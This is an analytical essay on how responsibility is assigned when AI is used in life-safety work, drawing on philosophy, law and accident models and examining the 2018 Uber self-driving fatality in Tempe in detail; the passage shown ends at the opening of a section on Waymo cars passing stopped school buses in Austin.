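# Who is responsible when teams use AI in life-safety work

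## What it means to be responsible for an AI-assisted decision

Life-safety work covers jobs whose main purpose is to prevent death or injury, such as guarding swimmers. Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many of these jobs, such as driving cars, looking for guns on security cameras, choosing military targets, answering emergency calls and reading medical images. They usually assign people to supervise the system. When it errs and someone dies, people argue about who was responsible. They also argue about whether one technical fault explains the death or everyone who should have caught the fault failed together, and about how much evidence people should have required before giving a machine the job. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers had vocabularies for such arguments long before AI. These vocabularies only partly overlap, and switching between them without noticing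 causes a good deal of confusion about particular accidents.

### A missed bleed and four kinds of responsibility

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a hospital that uses an AI tool to find bleeding in the brain. The tool marks suspect regions on head CT scans and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. Extending their example slightly, suppose the tool gives a low probability to a scan that does show a bleed, the radiologist on duty agrees with it, and the patient goes home and dies.

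Many people contributed to this. A developer built the tool. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that put it to use. A manager set how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. The radiologist is the operator. A senior colleague, the checker, audits some of the diagnoses afterwards, and a safety officer monitors whether the tool is becoming less accurate. A regulator allowed the tool onto the market. Oversight, in the broad sense, is everything these people do to detect, stop or correct the tool's errors, and much of it happens far from the patient. In the scheme of Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects one report on the spot, a designer follows results over many patients and retrains the tool, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. Only the radiologist could have saved this patient on the day, which is one reason people look at her first.

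Responsibility has at least four meanings, which *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means only being a cause, or a salient one, of what happened, so an AI tool has it as much as the radiologist who uses it. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a job. For example, the radiologist has to read the scan, and the safety officer has to check whether the tool's accuracy is falling. Someone is morally responsible if she deserves blame or praise for what happened, and legally responsible if she must pay compensation, obey a legal order or face punishment.

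People often bear one kind of responsibility for a decision without bearing the others. A safety officer who never looked at the AI's accuracy figures failed in his role even if the patient would have died anyway. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it. A radiologist whose screen showed her the wrong patient's scan helped cause the resulting death, but few people would blame her.

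On the standard view, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets it out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is morally to blame for an outcome only if they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Neither excuse always holds. Ignorance does not excuse someone who chose not to know or neglected to find out. Thompson does not require a manager to have foreseen the particular mistake, only that he should have known mistakes of that kind were likely. An official who says she had no choice usually means that she did not choose her options. So if the manager allowed forty seconds a scan, judging the radiologist fairly means asking what a radiologist could do in that time and whether she could have refused to work that way.

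### In the loop and on the loop

The radiologist is a "human in the loop" if the system does nothing until she has approved or answered, for example if no report can leave the department without her signature. She is a "human on the loop" if the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in, such as by moving a scan back up the queue after the tool has sent it to the bottom. A safety driver in a self-driving test car is also on the loop.

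Either arrangement is demanding for the human, and psychologists have named some of the ways it goes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch. All three affect careful people too. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make the overseer responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, while looking like human control from outside.

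### Many hands, and the nearest pair

Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to government policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. This is the problem of many hands, and AI development adds more contributors. Ryan and colleagues point out that several organisations may have gathered the training data, developers build on free software written by strangers, and a model may keep changing after delivery. The specification may be as vague as "recognise road signs on UK roads in typical weather", so nobody can say for certain whether a given error breaches it.

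Thompson argues that neither individual nor organisational responsibility is a complete answer. If we hold only individuals responsible, we punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, or we let them "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. If we hold only the organisation responsible, its members are all equally guilty or all excused. He thinks investigators could pursue individuals much further than they usually do, but he concedes that after a large disaster, everyone's faults added together still seem too small for the harm. His remedy is to name people in advance whose job is to monitor the organisation's structure and change it, so that if something goes wrong again, someone clearly had that duty. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which he admits are in conflict, since the best inside knowledge comes from friends in the organisation.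 The remedy also doesn't settle who is responsible for an accident that has already happened.

In the meantime responsibility tends to settle on whoever stood closest. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system that she barely controlled. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the moral one protects the reputation of the technology at the operator's expense. (Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for much the same thing.)

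One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automation passed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made the fatal error, but the nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Airbus knew that the sensors on this model iced up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports opened with the pilots' role in the crash.

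Elish does not think that every automated system has a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine deliver a dose while showing the technician that it had delivered none. The blame went to the manufacturer. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already established fault, and the technician could tell that something was wrong only when patients felt pain. So an operator seems most at risk of becoming the crumple zone when the news breaks at once and the operator could, in principle, have done something.

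Her evidence is press coverage of a few accidents she chose, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. Experiments now give the idea some independent support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 participants, who assigned a person more responsibility for a shared mistake when the person's partner was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as that person. Still, whether the term applies depends on the case. An operator who had the time, information and authority to stop the harm is at fault, whatever the machine did.

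### One cause or a failing system

Investigators often begin by looking for but-for causes, the factors without which the harm would not have happened. This test is simple and identifies somebody's act, which a court needs. In the hospital case, however, it identifies too many causes. The patient might have lived if the tool had scored the scan correctly, if the radiologist had looked for longer, or if the manager had set a lower quota, and the test does not rank these factors. On Thompson's account, anyone who singles out one of them as *the* cause is also applying another standard, often a judgement about what we were entitled to expect of the person involved.

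Under the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without a person's act, sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a colleague would have signed the report if the radiologist had refused. The radiologist can truthfully say that her refusal would have changed nothing, but her colleague could use the same excuse. The usual fix is to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

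A harder problem is deciding how far back to trace the causes of an accident. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that a "root cause" is only the point at which the analyst stopped going backwards, and that an analyst who wants to assign blame stops on reaching someone suitable. Her example is an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R into the flight computer, as the chart suggested. The computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of the mistake, including that the pilot failed to verify the course, that the chart and the computer used different identifiers, that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicates, and that no worldwide standard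 existed for navigation databases. All seven account for the events, so an investigator's choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

The psychologist James Reason proposed a broader model of how accidents happen. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it as a series of barriers between a hazard and its victim, each with holes like a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Others are latent failures, which *It is time to talk about people* describes as weaknesses that contribute to active failures when stress is added. In the hospital, the radiologist's agreement with the tool is an active failure, while the quota and an audit that samples too few scans are latent ones.

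Reason's Swiss cheese model draws attention to every layer of defence, but it can mislead when AI is one of the layers. A second check helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. But if a radiologist sees the tool's low score before she looks at the scan, automation bias tends to make her miss what the tool missed, so two checks on the organisation chart may amount to little more than one. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes Reason's model with the chain-of-event models, and notes that the model an investigator starts from shapes what the investigation finds. An investigator who starts from Reason's model will look for things that failed.

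Leveson objects that an accident can happen even when no part fails. She describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal of low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents went into the atmosphere. Every part had met its specification. Leveson therefore treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that someone or something, at some level from the software up to the government, did not keep the system within necessary limits.

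*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) examines the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, a protection system shut a discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed. This trapped gas, and the pressure burst the reactor. The operators had turned up the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms, and Leveson thinks most accident reports would call this human failure and stop there. But the operators had no training in starting up the plant and no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone, including the designers, believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it. This had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed and nobody had repeated the test, although similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites. A hospital makes the same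 kind of mistake if it buys a scanner unlike the ones its AI tool was trained on and does not retest the tool.

She models each level of the organisation as a control loop, in which a controller has a responsibility, the authority to act and some feedback about the result. This is a useful test for anyone supervising AI, because a person who has the responsibility but lacks the authority or the feedback is not controlling anything.

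An analysis of this sort can miss individual wrongdoing. Once the quota, the training, the inspectors and the designers all appear in the diagram, readers can easily conclude that the system was to blame. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for describing the institutional failures at length while deliberately declining to judge the officials who made key decisions. He argues that this left a poorer guide for later officials. The method also requires a lot of information. Leveson had to guess at some of the managers' reasons at Moerdijk because the investigators had not asked. It seems best to use the two approaches to answer separate questions. But-for reasoning identifies acts on the day without which the accident would not have happened, and an account of defences or controls explains why someone was likely to commit such an act sooner or later.

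### Putting a number on it

Neither approach gives a way to compare how responsible different people are. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed one. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, the outcome already depends on each of the six supporters, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, yet it would be odd to say that nobody caused the victory. Five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter has degree 1/6. Anyone who was not a cause has degree 0.

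If three reviewers all approved an action that turned out to be harmful, their responsibility depends on how many refusals would have been needed to stop it.

| Refusals needed to stop the action | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three | 2 | 1/3 |

Under the first rule the degrees of responsibility add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of guilt. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern's restatement of the theory, stresses that they do not behave like probabilities. The rule that makes harm hardest to stop also gives each reviewer the lowest degree, which is a little perverse. Including more people in the model partly addresses this. If the model includes the manager who chose the two-refusal rule over a one-refusal rule, he also has degree 1/2, because one reviewer would have to refuse before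 his choice made a difference. If the analyst leaves him out, he has no degree at all, and no calculation will reveal the omission.

Chockler and Halpern define degree of responsibility for cases where all the facts are known. Degree of blame depends on what the agent knew, and is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Likewise, suppose a reviewer knows that her two colleagues have approved an action, and she puts the chance of harm at one in ten. Her degree of blame for approving it is 1/10 if her refusal alone would stop the action, and 1/20 if it takes two refusals.

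The calculation can use what the reviewer believed or what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs, but high relative to what a competent doctor would have read and checked. If the file on the reviewer's desk would have raised her estimate to nine in ten, a lawyer will say her degree of blame is 9/10, not 1/10. The formula does not specify which set of beliefs to use, and that choice is often the whole dispute.

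The definitions also leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, among other things. Chockler and Halpern admit many of these omissions and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A sole voter and one of the hundred majority voters in a 100–99 win both have a degree of responsibility of 1, though the voter in the majority may well feel less responsible. American courts often refuse to reduce one wrongdoer's liability even when another also caused the injury.

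For teams that supervise AI, the measure's more serious gaps concern duty, workload and authority. It assigns the same degree of responsibility to a reviewer whose job is to find faults and a colleague who signed as a courtesy, or to a reviewer who had a day for the file and one who had forty seconds. It can account for formal inequalities in power. In Halpern's restatement, when one voter controls eight votes and another three, the first has degree 1 and the second 1/2. But it treats refusal as equally open to everyone, even though refusing is harder for a junior reviewer who has seen what happens to people who refuse.

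### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines one part of authority, which is how the human's answer can affect the machine's output. It borrows from the theory of computation, where mathematicians study programs that can consult an outside source of answers. Here that source is a person, and a question to that person counts as a real query only if different answers lead to different possible outputs.

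They call the arrangement trivial monitoring if the machine sends the person no real queries and the person can only let it proceed or halt it. It is an endpoint action if the machine sends exactly one query, at the end, and outputs the person's answer. It is an involved interaction if the machine sends more than one query, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance. In their example, a route planner may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with her, starting with the destination.

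This classification is separate from the distinction between in and on the loop, which concerns timing. A radiologist who must sign every report is in the loop, but she is still only a trivial monitor if all she can do is sign or block what the tool has written. "Trivial" refers to the computation, and blocking a bad report can still save a life. The Chockler–Halpern measure therefore gives an awkward result. It makes her a moral crumple zone by assigning her degree 1 responsibility for any harm that her refusal would have prevented, although she contributed nothing to the reading.

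Telling the arrangements apart in practice is harder than defining them, because a system can prompt a person for many answers and use none of them. Human limits also matter, because twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 2^20 options, but no one can read a list of a million routes. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add five places to look for failure: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They expect trivial monitors to suffer most from fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to press stop. With an endpoint action, the risks are concentrated at one moment, when a poor display or too little time can ruin the only human judgement in the process. In long interactions, roles can become unclear, and many small exchanges that look like engagement may change very little. The list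 is based on ethics consultations with start-up companies and a reading of the literature, so it can serve as a checklist but does not show how often each failure occurs.

They favour involved interaction, because the person learns something about what the machine is doing from every real query. But they also describe a drawback they call unavoidable. More exchanges between human and machine make it easier to follow how the decision was reached, but harder to attribute the result to either. When the only exchange is a single yes or no at the end, the result is easy to attribute but the reasoning stays hidden.

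"Unavoidable" may be too strong. If the developer keeps a log and can rerun the system with one answer changed, an investigator can at least apply the counterfactual test and see whether that answer was decisive. But the person's later answers depended on what the machine showed her after the earlier ones. If her third answer had been different, she might have given a different fourth, and no log records what it would have been.

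## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, so Uber was both developer and deployer. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. She was on the loop, meaning she was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

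The car recorded what its sensors detected, what its software predicted and where Vasquez was looking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used these recordings to reconstruct the crash almost second by second. Few AI accidents have such good evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also includes simulations by Volvo and Uber of how the car would have behaved with different equipment or software.

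### The last six seconds

About six seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console. At almost the same moment, Uber's system detected Herzberg, who was about 350 feet ahead and walking from left to right across the car's side of the road. The car was doing 44 mph. The street had lighting, and nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
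|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and staying still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
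| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal for its type. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. But every time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and the sensors kept detecting her, but the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was crossing.

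The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because Uber had not programmed it to assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk intended to cross. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked someone continuously and classified them as a pedestrian throughout.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for this to work, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and look for another path, and so that the driver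 could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave the driver no audible alert when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

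The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had already looked up about one second before impact, so the alert was no use to her. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Volvo had built the car with a system that warned the driver and braked automatically for pedestrians. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

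The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a test track with the same model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Braking hard at once would therefore probably have saved her even that late.

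### One operator and few checks

When Vasquez started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017. It had installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and using one person per car let it run more cars. The NTSB thought the tablet could not fully replace the second person, who may notice a hazard and whose presence reminds the operator to do the job. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to enter the notes.

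Uber's training was reasonably thorough. It lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. Operators learned to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to expect jaywalkers. They told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber banned operators from using a phone while operating a car, and its disciplinary policy made doing so a firing offence.

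Uber did much less to check whether operators followed the rules. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with so little checking, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, had never been disciplined, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

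By Thompson's standard, Uber's managers should have known that such lapses were likely, since they had 18 examples. In Leveson's terms, they had responsibility for the operators, authority to discipline them, and a source of feedback that they had installed but hardly used.

The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager, or formal safety plan. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment and after accidents, but Vasquez never took one, even after the crash. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue affected her driving, but it treated the missing tests as evidence that the company followed its own rules loosely.

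Arizona did little to make up for this. According to Phoenix New Times, Governor Doug Ducey had invited Uber with a promise of looser regulation. Companies did not have to apply to the state before testing. Under an order Ducey issued 17 days before the crash, they had to send the state a written statement that their cars met some basic requirements, but only if they tested the cars with nobody inside. In effect, Arizona treated the safety driver as a sufficient precaution and did not ask whether the company had a plan for keeping the driver attentive. Federal regulators had no safety standards for automated driving systems, and sending them a safety self-assessment was voluntary.

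### The investigators' finding and the prosecutors' choice

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency
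- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing

The board attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. It did not name the discarded positions or the disabled Volvo brakes in this statement, but it criticised both elsewhere.

A statement of probable cause does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars using NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. But the list names an individual first and a company second, which is easy to read as a ranking. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, spread the criticism more evenly in a concurring statement. He argued that Uber's managers had also become complacent about the automation, because they dropped the second operator when things seemed to be going well.

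The criminal case turned out very differently for Uber and for Vasquez. Tempe is in Maricopa County, which had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) explains that the county referred the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her letter recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen that night.

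The law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned in WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019) that the letter did not exonerate Uber or put its conduct beyond criticism. Prosecutors could still have charged individual managers or employees. Herzberg's family had settled with Uber soon after the crash.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) suspended her sentence, placed her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The court left the offence "undesignated", which in Arizona means it counts as a misdemeanour for most purposes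 until a judge classifies it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

### A paid monitor who looked away

Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) quotes the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, telling the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. According to 12News, Brady added that the company relied on Vasquez as its eyes and ears. The recordings strongly support this argument. Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console while the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She had also looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

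Her account with a video service was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until after the crash, and the car reached the public road at about 9:19. If she was watching, she had decided to do so before the car had driven a mile by itself that evening. That would differ from complacency, which is often a gradual drift of attention that a person does not choose.

Accounts still differ on what Vasquez was looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, but its records show no input from her around the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, although the place where the NTSB thought the phone was lay outside the camera's view. Her lawyers later said, as Newsday reported, that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. Her plea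 ended the case without a trial, so no jury decided between these accounts. If her lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but she may have been doing so for her employer.

Neither of the standard excuses fits her well. She knew the rule, she knew that pedestrians crossed there, and nobody forced her to look down. She could also have taken control at any moment by touching the brake.

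The argument that the operator was a moral crumple zone starts with her job, which was to monitor automation. The NTSB reviewed research on this task and concluded that people are very bad at it and get worse as the automation fails less often. After 73 uneventful trips, an operator has learned from experience that looking away has no consequences. Uber made her the main safeguard in an emergency. It had removed her colleague, switched off the car's factory automatic braking, and programmed its own system to wait one second for her to act, without telling her. Her lawyer told the court that with only one person in the car, such a crash was bound to happen eventually.

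Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how poorly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming the operator as the cause. This seems only partly right, because a lapse can be both predictable and culpable. An employer who leaves cash lying around can expect theft, but the thief is still guilty. The criticism does, however, show a weakness in using the probable cause to guide prevention. If the operator's distraction was a typical effect of complacency, as the NTSB wrote, then replacing her with someone else under the same conditions would have left much the same risk.

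The term "moral crumple zone" therefore describes the distribution of blame better than it describes Vasquez's conduct. Elish's typical operator barely controls the system, but Vasquez could take control whenever she wanted. She was at fault, but prosecutors charged only her, even though her choice endangered people near one car and Uber's choices endangered people near all 40 of its test cars in Tempe. The plea bargain reduced this imbalance somewhat, since probation for endangerment is much milder than a conviction for homicide, but it moved none of the blame to Uber.

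### Removing one factor at a time

Investigators could apply the but-for test fairly well to the factors inside the car, but no experiment or simulation exists for the decisions that Uber and Arizona had made months earlier.

| Factor removed | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez's distraction | Probably no crash, or a milder one | Sight lines and braking tests |
| Uber's old prediction software | No crash | Uber's simulation with newer software |
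| The switching-off of Volvo's brakes | Probably no crash, or impact below 10 mph | Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test |
| The one-second braking delay alone | Probably still a serious crash | Rough calculation from the recorded speeds |
| The change to one operator | Perhaps no crash | Judgement only |
| Uber's failure to review the video | Perhaps no crash | Judgement only |
| Uber's lack of safety management | Perhaps no crash | Judgement only |
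| Arizona's light supervision | Perhaps no crash | Judgement only |
| Herzberg's decision to cross there | No crash | Follows from the events |

If Vasquez had been attentive, she would very likely have slowed the car and probably have avoided Herzberg, but the margin was smaller than the NTSB's calculation suggests. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped if she had braked within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the curve before the crash site. But someone supervising the car, rather than driving it, also has to judge whether it will respond to a pedestrian by itself, as it usually does. Making that judgment, and waiting until a collision was imminent as Uber expected operators to do, would have used up some of the 1.9 seconds. The evidence about visibility is also imperfect. A police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he was driving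 at 5 mph in a test of how far away he could see her.

In Uber's simulation with its September 2018 software, the car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time. This is strong evidence against the old software as a whole. But Uber had changed several things by then, so the simulation does not show whether keeping her previous positions would have been enough by itself.

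Removing the braking delay alone would probably have achieved little, because two other restrictions also kept the car from making use of its last 1.2 seconds. Uber did not let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, and the car could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have needed more than a second to reach full permitted braking. If Uber had removed the delay and allowed hard braking in unavoidable collisions, the car would still have hit Herzberg at over 30 mph, by a rough calculation. If Uber had also removed the limit on how quickly braking could increase, so that braking of 0.71 g began immediately, the speed at impact would have been below 20 mph, which she would have been much more likely to survive.

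A second operator might have seen Herzberg, or might have been typing a note. The stronger argument for having one is that few people would stream television beside a colleague who could report them. Nobody knows whether Vasquez had done this before, but if she had, a supervisor who reviewed a few hours of her video might have caught her. Proper safety management would have made both precautions more likely, and might have led someone to question the disabled brakes. If Arizona had required a plan for managing inattentive operators, Uber would at least have had to write one. These factors are less directly connected to the death and harder to prove, but correcting any of them would also have reduced the risk of other crashes.

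Signs forbade pedestrians to cross where Herzberg did, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. But a brick path across the median looked as if the city had meant it for walking, and her husband and daughter sued Tempe over it. The crash would not have happened if she had not been crossing, but Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings. It would be strange to give hers much weight in judging a car that Uber was testing on city streets.

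If we accept the most likely answers, Vasquez, Herzberg and whoever at Uber decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking each have a degree of responsibility of 1 on the Chockler–Halpern measure. Their degrees of blame differ because they could not all foresee the same things. Uber's engineers and managers had months to consider that the car might not recognise a pedestrian, while Vasquez had her job instructions and the experience of 73 trips that had gone well.

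### What Uber changed, and who watches the safety driver

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had corrected most of the faults described above. The software now kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and the car now braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

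Uber also left Volvo's braking system on. To do this, it moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority. The technical conflict that had led Uber to disable Volvo's system was real, but it took less than a year to solve. Uber had also feared that without the delay the car would brake for hazards that weren't there. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it had tested this only at low speeds.

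Two people again sat in each car. The one in the driver's seat did nothing but monitor, for at most four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera system tracked where that person was looking. If they looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. On the night of the crash, such a system could have detected Vasquez looking away many times before the car reached Herzberg. It can't detect when someone is looking at the road but thinking about something else, so it works better as an addition to a second person than as a replacement.

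Uber moved training and operational safety into a separate safety department, whose new head had a background in safety management. The company expected a full safety management system to take four to five years. The NTSB welcomed these changes but noted that they applied to only one company among several dozen.

At the time of the NTSB's report, other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. Pennsylvania asked companies to explain how they would handle tired or inattentive operators, and above 25 mph it asked for either a second person in the car or extra training for a single operator. All six companies testing there had obtained the state's voluntary permit, and all used two operators. California required a permit, under which the operator had to be driving or actively monitoring the car. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require safety self-assessments and check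 whether each company monitored its operators' attention adequately. These arrangements date from 2018 and 2019, so they are a poor guide to how closely companies watch their safety drivers in 2026.

California had a separate permit for testing with nobody in the car, and a company holding it had to monitor the vehicle remotely and continuously. By early 2019 only Waymo had obtained one.

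## Waymo cars and stopped school buses in Austin, 2025–2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so they have no safety driver like the one in Tempe. In the school year that began in August 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly filmed these cars driving past buses that had stopped for children. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars hit nobody in these incidents. The company found and corrected a software fault, but the violations continued, so this is a good case for testing whether one technical cause can explain a series of errors.

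### The fault that Waymo found

The first federal inquiry followed an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. On 17 October, after media coverage, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), similar incidents had probably happened before, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

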